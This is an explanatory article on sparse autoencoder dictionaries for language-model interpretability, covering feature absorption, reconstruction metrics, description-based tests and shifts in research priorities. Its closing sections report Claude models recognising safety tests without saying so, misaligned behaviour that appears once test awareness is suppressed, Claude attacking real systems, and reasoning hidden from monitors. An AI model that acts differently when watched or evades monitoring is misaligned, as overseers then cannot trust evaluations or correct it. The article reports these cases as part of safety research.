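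These rates depend on the thresholds. The absorbing feature needed a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, but random directions in Gemma's residual stream typically have similarities about 0.02 above or below zero, so roughly one in nine would pass. The test therefore relies mainly on its other requirement, that the feature have a large effect on the answer. According to the survey, the researchers set three thresholds by hand and did not estimate false positives, and the tests on trained models cover only first-letter spelling. Chanin and colleagues think they probably undercounted, because they left out cases in which several features shared the absorbed direction or the general feature was only weakened.

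The proof also has limits, according to the survey. It covers only one family of dictionaries, with perpendicular directions, activations of equal strength and no biases, so it does not establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs anything. The measured rates use a probe's direction as the standard, and that direction may not be a unit of the model. The proof does show that absorption can occur without superposition, since its two directions don't overlap. Absorption is therefore a fault of the dictionary and not evidence about how the model stores its features.

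The Arabic feature A/1/3450 has the same kind of gap at "al-", where A/1/3134 is active instead. If the direction of A/1/3134 also contains what A/1/3450 normally contributes, this is absorption. Otherwise, the two features have divided Arabic text between them. The ablation that Chanin and colleagues ran on "short" could show which is true.

### What the training objective allows

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (June 2026) fills part of the gap that the proof leaves. Its theory uses the same kind of objective as the 2023 autoencoder but allows any non-negative feature activations, whereas a real autoencoder can use only those its encoder can compute. The condition that no feature may be active only while another is active made splitting optimal, and it also explains absorption.

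A dictionary for a model that represents "dog" and "labrador" can meet the condition by replacing "dog" with a feature for each breed, which is called splitting. It can also keep a "dog" feature that responds only to dogs of no listed breed, which is called absorption. Both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. So if a model represented "dog" and "labrador" as separate units, the accurate list would not be an optimal dictionary.

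The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so they don't determine which of these arrangements training reaches. They also don't apply to every kind of autoencoder, since the general "a" feature returned in the largest dictionary of Peng and colleagues. But a dictionary for GPT-2 Small trained with an ordinary autoencoder did fit the theory. When 3,700 of its features were tested on the kind of web text used in training, none of their roughly 14 million pairs broke the condition.

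Some pairs of features did break this pattern on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one feature responded to French loan words and was rarely active on the training text. On French Wikipedia, it was active across much of the text, including everywhere a certain grammatical feature was active. Which features count as separate therefore depends partly on the text used to train the dictionary.

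By the same theory, a dictionary with no size limit could grow until every data point has its own feature. If two features together reproduce an activation vector, a new feature pointing at that vector can reproduce it just as accurately with a smaller penalty. For example, the penalty falls from 2 to √2 if the two features are perpendicular unit vectors, each with an activation of 1. Model A's autoencoders were trained on about 8 billion vectors, so its full list could have as many as 8 billion entries, each meaning little more than "this token in this passage".

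Data points can share a feature if they lie in the same direction from the dictionary's shared bias and differ only in their distance from it. In a small test, the points formed a cross in two dimensions and the dictionary had room for 30 features, but only four became active, one for each arm.

The conjecture would therefore hold if no more than one underlying feature were ever active at a time. Each feature would form an arm like those of the cross, and a large enough dictionary would recover them all. But most accounts of superposition assume that several features are active at once, and an unlimited dictionary would then list their combinations. The list would still stabilize eventually, but its entries would not be the units that the model uses.

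A real autoencoder would probably stop splitting earlier. Its encoder makes each feature active on only one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can't single out a vector surrounded by others. But that stopping point would depend on the encoder and might not match the model's own units.

### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues studied the same question experimentally. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and tested completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one.

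One dictionary had 768 features and a larger one had 1,536. Adding all the larger dictionary's features that had no close counterpart in the smaller one reduced the smaller one's reconstruction error by almost 10%, which is about half of the difference in error between the two. One of the features missing from the smaller dictionary was for "make sure". Where that feature was inactive, the error was 2.70 for the smaller dictionary and 2.23 for the larger. Where it was active, the errors were 3.29 and 2.52, so the gap was more than 50% wider.

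The small dictionary seems to have had no broader feature that covered "make sure", since the most similar ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. This suggests that it was not just a less detailed summary. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B when they compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features, but they had to lower the threshold for telling new features from familiar ones from 0.7 to 0.4. Across the GPT-2 dictionaries, the error fell with every doubling in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, and had not levelled off at the largest.

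The September 2026 survey describes hedging, an error in which a dictionary with fewer features than the model combines correlated features into a single direction because this lowers the reconstruction error. Hedging gets worse as the dictionary gets smaller. A small dictionary therefore omits some features and mixes others, while a large one has more absorption.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues used the second autoencoder described earlier, which breaks feature directions into parts. The Einstein feature had a part for words starting with a capital E, and the rugby feature had one for words starting with R. Absorption would produce such parts, because it would put the direction for a first letter inside the features for particular words. Other parts look more like associations, such as the part for Californian cities in the feature for the Android operating system.

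They also replaced each part with the most similar direction from an ordinary small dictionary and retrained only the encoder. The fit became only slightly worse, so the large dictionary's features are to a considerable extent combinations of the small dictionary's features. According to the survey, these results count against treating single features as canonical, but the second autoencoder worked only on directions, with no test of activations or interventions. The model may use the Einstein direction as a whole, even though a shorter list of parts describes it fairly well.

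### Whether two runs agree

If a model has a unique list of features, retraining the dictionary on the same model with a different random seed should produce the same list. Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of 3,072 features for GPT-2 Small, trained with different seeds, and found that 94% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

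That is far more than chance would give, but the threshold is loose. Directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and several features in one dictionary may share a counterpart in the other. Paulo and Belrose found considerable disagreement between dictionaries for a single model, though less for those trained with an L1 penalty. The two results may be compatible, since the GPT-2 dictionaries used a sparsity penalty and their features had to match only roughly.

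The survey reports that the unstable features studied by Gerasimov and colleagues mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text and had weak effects individually. Together, though, they lay in a subspace that recurred from run to run. In a flat plane, for example, any two perpendicular directions are enough to describe every point, so two dictionaries can capture the same plane with different pairs of directions. Both dictionaries then contain the same information, but a description of a feature in one may not match any feature in the other.

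Runs can also agree for reasons unrelated to the model. Brzozowski and Chung traced the reputed stability of one newer design, the archetypal dictionary, to runs that all started from the same initial directions. They found no advantage when the starting points were independent. Even independent runs share an objective, so if absorbing "starts with S" into "short" lowers the penalty in one run, it does so in the next, and the two dictionaries may well agree on the same distorted feature.

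### A list at a chosen level of detail

Bricken and colleagues had already allowed that there may be no correct list. They wrote that in some theories of superposition, the question of the right number of features may not be well posed. In others there is a right number, but missing it matters little because dictionary learning will "fail gracefully" and show the underlying features at a coarser or finer resolution. The missing "make sure" feature and the silent "starts with S" feature are worse failures than they described. But they were still right that a list can be useful without being unique.

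Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. When they used single features to detect known concepts in eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. When they tried to remove one concept without disturbing others, larger dictionaries generally did worse. The survey reports a similar trade-off in SAEBench, where increasing the size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and automatic readability scores for every type of autoencoder, but worsened absorption for every type except Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together.

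Any of these lists may be good enough for exploring a model. A researcher who uses A/1 to discover that the model distinguishes kinds of base64 text doesn't need the three base64 features to be the only possible division. Monitoring is more demanding. Chanin and colleagues single out bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where a feature needs to track the whole concept, because a feature that doesn't activate on arbitrary examples is unreliable for monitoring. Their probes for first letters outperformed every dictionary, so a probe may be the better detector for a concept that someone can label in advance. A dictionary can still reveal concepts that nobody thought to label, but a researcher who finds no feature for a concept can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

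## How much of the model's behaviour was accounted for

A dictionary without the rarest features could still account for most of what the MLP layer does, since a feature active on one token in ten million hardly affects the average prediction. Bricken and colleagues made coverage one of their conditions for a useful decomposition, but how much of the layer their features covered was the question they felt least able to answer. Their main figure is that the A/1 dictionary recovers 79% of what the MLP layer contributes to the model's predictions.

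### Loss recovered

The measurement takes three runs of the model on the same text. The first run leaves the model unchanged. The second sets all 512 neuron activations to zero, which deletes the layer. The third replaces the activations *x* with the autoencoder's reconstruction *x̂* and lets the rest of the model continue as usual. The share of the loss that the dictionary recovers is

(*L*<sub>zero</sub> − *L*<sub>dict</sub>) / (*L*<sub>zero</sub> − *L*<sub>model</sub>)

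A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is no better than deleting the MLP layer scores 0%. In an invented example, the loss is 3.50 for the unchanged model, 4.50 without the MLP layer, and 3.71 with reconstructions. Deleting the layer raises the loss by 1.00, and using the reconstructions instead avoids 0.79 of that increase, so the score is 79%.

More features or a weaker L1 penalty both raise the score. A/5, with 131,072 features, recovers 94.5%.

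Bricken and colleagues advise readers to take these numbers "with a significant grain of salt". Their biggest worry is that a percentage of the loss may be misleading, because they expect a long tail of features in which each further gain needs more features than the one before. Their two published scores fit that expectation. A/5 has 32 times as many features as A/1, and the shortfall drops from 21% to 5.5%. That is five doublings, each removing on average a little under a quarter of the remaining shortfall. At that rate, reducing the shortfall to 1% would take about ten million features for a layer of 512 neurons. Two points are far too few for a forecast, but they illustrate how the last few percent could need many more features than all the rest.

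The researchers also say that their features are not completely monosemantic and that some may not be interpretable at all. Uninterpretable features count towards the score just as interpretable ones do, so the share of the layer's effect that people can interpret is lower than 79% by an unknown amount.

The researchers still think the 79% measures something real, because ablating a feature or holding it at a high value changes the model's predictions in the way the feature's interpretation suggests. This is good evidence that the model uses those particular features, but it doesn't show that anyone understands 79% of the model's behaviour.

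### Why the baseline is weak

The score compares the dictionary with a model whose MLP layer has been deleted. Training adjusted the rest of the model to work with that layer, so deleting it may do more damage than never having had it, and even a crude substitute could do better than deletion. The autoencoder might do better even with no features active, because the decoder would still output its shared bias. That bias started out as a typical activation vector and is probably closer to the real activations than 512 zeros are.

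Some researchers therefore prefer to replace the activations with their average. If that gave a loss of 4.20 in the invented example, the layer would reduce the loss by only 0.70, and the dictionary would recover 0.49 of that, or 70%. A tougher test would compare model A, running on reconstructions, with a one-layer model that has fewer neurons and was trained from scratch. If 100 neurons were enough to match model A's loss, the dictionary would have preserved about as much predictive ability as 100 neurons can provide.

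The problem is worse in larger models, where researchers often apply dictionaries to the residual stream. Setting the whole stream to zero halfway through a model wipes out everything computed before that point. If this raises the loss from 2.0 to 12.0, and replacing the stream with a dictionary's reconstruction raises it only to 2.1, the dictionary scores 99%. But in a good model, a rise of 0.1 can mean a large drop in ability.

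In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq proposed measuring the damage from inserting a dictionary into a model by how much training compute a model would need to reach the damaged model's loss. Extrapolating from published scaling curves, he estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time into a model's residual stream usually made the model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. That estimate was for one dictionary at one layer. Tracing how features in different layers interact requires inserting several, which may do further damage.

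A simplified scaling curve shows how a score of 99% can occur with a loss this large. Suppose that no model can get its loss below 1.7, and that the distance above this floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 increases the distance from 0.3 to 0.4, so the damaged model matches one trained with 0.75<sup>1/0.15</sup> of the original compute, or about 15%. For a weaker model, an equal rise from 3.7 to 3.8 leaves it matching one trained with 72% of the original compute. Bushnaq made the same point by comparing models with losses of 1.5 and 4.5, since an increase of half a unit is much worse for the better model. He added that a dictionary might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit.

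Leo Gao, who had studied dictionaries for GPT-4, basically agreed. He called loss recovered against a zero baseline "really quite wonky" and said it gives misleadingly big numbers. According to *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao and his colleagues found that GPT-4 with a dictionary inserted had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Neel Nanda replied that Bushnaq's argument seemed right to him, but that the appropriate scaling curve is hard to find, so he usually reports the plain increase in loss.

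This conversion would be especially awkward for the 2023 result. Anthropic trained model A for far longer than is usual for its size, so it does not lie on a curve for compute-optimal models. The last part of such a long training run improves the loss very little, so even a slight increase in loss could cancel the gains from a large share of the run. A comparison with models that have fewer neurons would be easier to interpret.

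Researchers have not settled on one measure since. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) treats the increase in loss as a key measure of a dictionary's quality. SAE Lens, a software library for working with these dictionaries, still used the zero baseline in early 2026, according to *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026). That post uses a formula of its own and warns readers not to confuse the two. On the invented numbers for a one-layer model, one and the same reconstruction gives four quite different impressions:

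| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Increase in loss | 0.21 |
| Loss recovered, against zero activations | 79% |
| Loss recovered, against average activations | 70% |
| The 2026 post's score, 2 − *L*<sub>dict</sub>/*L*<sub>model</sub> | 94% |

Further training can also reduce the damage directly. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* reports that a brief final stage of training on the model's predictions significantly narrows the gap in loss with little extra compute. But after such training, logit weights no longer provide the independent check they did in 2023. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* instead adjusts the language model to suit the dictionary, so the dictionary describes a slightly different model from the one people set out to explain.

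### Swapping the activations for descriptions

With any baseline, the score measures reconstruction from the features' exact activations and doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the features. If someone shuffled all the labels in A/1, giving the Arabic feature the DNA label, for example, the dictionary would still recover 79%.

Bricken and colleagues described a test that would also evaluate the features' written descriptions. A language model would read a feature's description and a passage of text, then predict the feature's activation on every token. Once it had done this for every feature, the decoder would turn the predicted activations into neuron activations, and the rest of the one-layer model would run on those. The loss would then measure how much of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions the descriptions can reproduce.

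The obvious way to do this is expensive because the explaining model has to run once for every feature at every token. For 100,000 features and one context of 4,096 tokens, that is about 410 million predictions. The researchers estimated in 2023 that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000, and a proper test would need many contexts. They thought cheaper approximations might exist.

Their estimate works out to 12.5 to 25 cents per feature. The 3,636 working features of A/1 would therefore have cost roughly $450 to $900 for one context, which a company that trains large language models could afford. The high price applies to dictionaries closer in size to A/5.

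In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose replaced one MLP layer of a language model with a transcoder, then had another language model predict the transcoder's feature activations from written descriptions. The loss rose about as much as it did when they replaced the layer's output with zeros, so on the 2023 paper's scale the descriptions recovered roughly nothing. They got similar results with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream.

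The features could still have had meaning, because descriptions that are each fairly good can fail together when their errors add up. Suppose each description in A/1 wrongly predicts activity on one token in a thousand. On an average token, between three and four of the 3,636 features would be wrongly predicted to be active. With 100,000 features, there would be 100 such errors. The 2023 scoring could not have detected an error rate that low. Paulo and Belrose concluded that much more detailed explanations are needed.

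Tests on one unit at a time, like the one Tigges and colleagues ran on neurons, give better results. But they left the rest of the model intact, so there were no errors elsewhere to add to those from the unit being tested.

A related method avoids fixed labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together to reconstruct activation vectors accurately. One copy turns a vector into a written description, and the other turns the description back into a vector. They report that the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

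Here the first copy sees the activation before it writes its explanation, whereas the 2023 proposal was to predict activations from the text and a description written in advance. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the explanation contains the information, but not that it describes a rule that holds for other texts. Training also rewards any wording that the second copy can decode, even if a person would read it differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly favour readable or faithful explanations, and they checked their case studies with other methods.

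### A dictionary 32 times the size of the layer

A dictionary has far more weights than the layer it explains, although an explanation is usually shorter than the thing it explains. The MLP layer of model A has 128 × 512 weights going in and the same number going out, for a total of 131,072. The encoder and decoder of A/1 each have 4,096 × 512 weights, for a total of 4,194,304, or 32 times as many as the layer. Biases add very little to either total. The ratio grows in proportion to the number of features, so A/5, which reached 94.5%, has 1,024 times as many weights as the layer.

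One can trim the dictionary a little without changing its effect on the predictions. Every feature's direction over the 512 neurons passes through a matrix that converts it into 128 numbers, so the dictionary could store those 128 numbers instead. That reduces the ratio for A/1 from 32 to about 20.

The extra weights make the model's activity easier to inspect. Only a small part of the dictionary is active on any token, and a person can look at each active feature separately, which is impossible with the neurons if most of them respond to mixtures. A list of 4,096 short descriptions is also far shorter than four million numbers. But the 79% was measured using the four million numbers, and nobody has measured how well the readable descriptions for A/1 would do in their place.

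The size of the dictionary is also a practical obstacle for large models. Bricken and colleagues considered an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary with 100 features per neuron. The dictionary would have about 20 billion weights, while the layer would have only 50 million if the residual stream were a quarter as wide as the layer, as in model A. Because many features would be rare, the autoencoder might also need a substantial fraction of the text used to train the language model. They thought training the dictionary could plausibly take more compute than training the model it describes.

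### Chains that run through the text

The researchers also traced some longer stretches of behaviour involving several features. Each token a language model produces becomes part of its input for the next step, so a feature can make a token more likely, and that token can then activate another feature. The researchers compared these chains to finite state automata, which are simple machines with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. The active feature corresponds to the current state, and the new token determines the next one.

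The shortest chain has one feature. The base64 feature in A/0 raises the scores of tokens such as "Qg" and "zA", which are plausible continuations of a base64 string. If the model writes one of them, the same feature becomes active again.

A chain of two features produces variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. A/0/207 activates on words in capitals and A/0/358 on underscores. Each raises the probability of the kind of token that activates the other.

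Similar pairs of features handle scripts whose characters the tokenizer splits in two. The Tamil letter ண becomes one token that roughly identifies the Tamil block of Unicode and another that identifies the letter within it, so the model alternates between a feature for beginnings and a feature for endings. Two features are also enough for Chinese, even though many common characters have their own token while others are split. A whole character or the end of a split one can be followed by either a whole character or the start of a split one, so a single feature covers both. The other feature is active on starts and predicts endings.

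Four features in A/0 form a simple system for HTML, the language of web pages. Following its main path produces text like `<div>`, a line break, two tabs and `<span>`. Another group produces chat-room lines, with a user name in angle brackets followed by a remark about the Ubuntu operating system. The researchers presumed that the Pile contains a lot of chat about Linux.

The software licence phrase that A/4 seems to have memorised is also a chain of features, and it appears only in dictionaries about as large as A/4. The features are nearly binary, and each responds to a very specific situation. The team had seen the same pattern when small artificial networks memorised their training data. The researchers expect such mechanisms to be very noisy in a model with so few neurons.

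"Towards Monosemanticity" avoids calling these chains of features circuits, the usual name for parts of a network that work together. During training, model A received only real text as input, never its own output. It learned each feature separately because the feature helped predict that text, and the chains exist because variable names and web pages follow regular patterns. A model trained by reinforcement learning learns from text it has generated, so its features could adapt to one another through the tokens they produce.

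The chains help show how a list of features turns into behaviour, but they leave out much of each prediction. After "ARRAY_MAX", one feature makes an underscore more likely, but whether the name continues also depends on the attention block, the direct path from the current token and every other active feature. Predicting how long such names run would require the probability of each step, which a feature's logit weights don't provide. One could test a chain by ablating one of its features while the model writes and checking whether the pattern stops or the rest of the model keeps it going.

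The clearest chains also come from A/0, which has only one feature per neuron and probably reconstructs the layer less well than A/1. In larger dictionaries, the features in each chain split and the diagrams became more complex. Even in A/0, the HTML system is incomplete. A/0/0 can lead to "href", the start of a link, but none of the system's four features describes what follows.

### What the dictionary leaves out

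The 79% is a share of the MLP layer's contribution alone. The model's attention block sends information directly to the output as well as to the MLP layer, and the current token also has a direct path to the output. Bricken and colleagues did not decompose either direct path.

The researchers found some behaviour that the MLP layer and the attention block appear to share. For example, the feature A/2/12310 predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". Attention alone could do this, since an attention head can combine two earlier pieces of information to favour a third, but the model also uses its MLP layer. Someone who studied only the dictionary would see part of how the model makes this prediction and might mistake it for the whole. The researchers thought attention layers might also be in superposition and that similar methods might help there, but said nobody had yet found a clear example.

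The dictionary also doesn't explain how the model's input makes a feature active. For example, the study shows that feature A/1/3450 is active on Arabic script and makes Arabic tokens more likely. The encoder weights show which neurons contribute to the feature, but not how the current token and the earlier text activate those neurons.

Describing features separately also leaves out how they combine on a single token. Apart from layer normalisation, their effects on the logits add up, but their effects on probabilities do not. Suppose a token has odds of 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%, and two features would each add 2 to its logit. Either one alone raises the probability to about 7%, and both together raise it to 35%. Each feature's effect is about 6 percentage points if the other is inactive and 28 if it is active. An ablation measures a feature's effect only in combination with the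 other features active at the time.

Bricken and colleagues expected that even if dictionaries worked perfectly, it would still be difficult to turn thousands or millions of small facts about features into an understanding of the model as a whole. They suggested that language models might do some of that work, but noted that leaving the task of understanding AI to AI systems might not be fully satisfying.

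### Attribution graphs and parameter decomposition

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic's researchers studied the missing interactions between features. They used transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders. Transcoders bypass the neurons inside each MLP layer, so a researcher can calculate how much each feature contributes to features in later layers on a given prompt. The researchers drew these contributions as an attribution graph, in which the points are input tokens, active features and possible outputs, and the lines show how strongly each affects the next.

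The graphs cover steps that the 2023 dictionaries could not, but they take the model's attention patterns as given, so they do not explain why the model attended to one earlier word rather than another. They also contain error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph describes one prompt, so a general account of the model would have to combine a great many of them.

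Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights instead of its activations. It looks for simple components that add up to the original weights and that let one switch off most of them on any given input without changing the output much. Each component is part of the model itself, and its weights show what it reads and writes. The approach can treat attention weights in the same way. Goodfire's VPD, whose results Linsefors cites, applies it to a small language model. The components still need interpretation, and people may not be able to understand them even when only a few are active.

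### Two teams change their aim

Two of the largest interpretability teams have since stopped treating a full account of a model as their main goal. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. One reason was disappointment with the progress of ambitious attempts, its own and others', to reverse-engineer models. The team wrote that dictionary learning "shows significant approximation error which shows no signs of going away". It also pointed to superposition across layers and to self-repair, in which other parts of a network make up for a component that a researcher has removed, which makes ablation results misleading. Current models are also harder to account for because they write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, and an account of one prediction covers very little of that.

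Loss recovered was a factor in the decision. Google DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders, and some of its designs recovered more loss at the same sparsity, but the team was later unsure what this had taught it. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for a dictionary to be good enough for a particular purpose.

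Researchers learned more by trying dictionaries on concrete tasks. They had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data than other classifiers, but this was mostly false. The dictionaries were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has facts about. When researchers already knew what they wanted to study, they did better by building a dataset for it.

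One of their examples was an Anthropic experiment that did not require a full account of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in its safety tests, partly because it often recognised that they were tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and dictionary features did not work better.

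Google DeepMind described the older goal as one bet among several, and said that researchers should judge it by what it achieves on real tasks, not by approximation error. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected that asking every project to show how it will have an impact steers people away from important science, which often begins with open-ended curiosity. Another, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, thought the disappointing outcome had been foreseeable.

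Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by decomposing them into readable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and is also studying how models think at other levels of abstraction.

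Most of Lindsey's reasons concern the models, not the dictionaries. Researchers increasingly need to find out why a model has misbehaved, including in recent cases where Claude attacked real computer systems. They also worry that reading a model's written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more important to monitor what happens inside the model.

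But Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.
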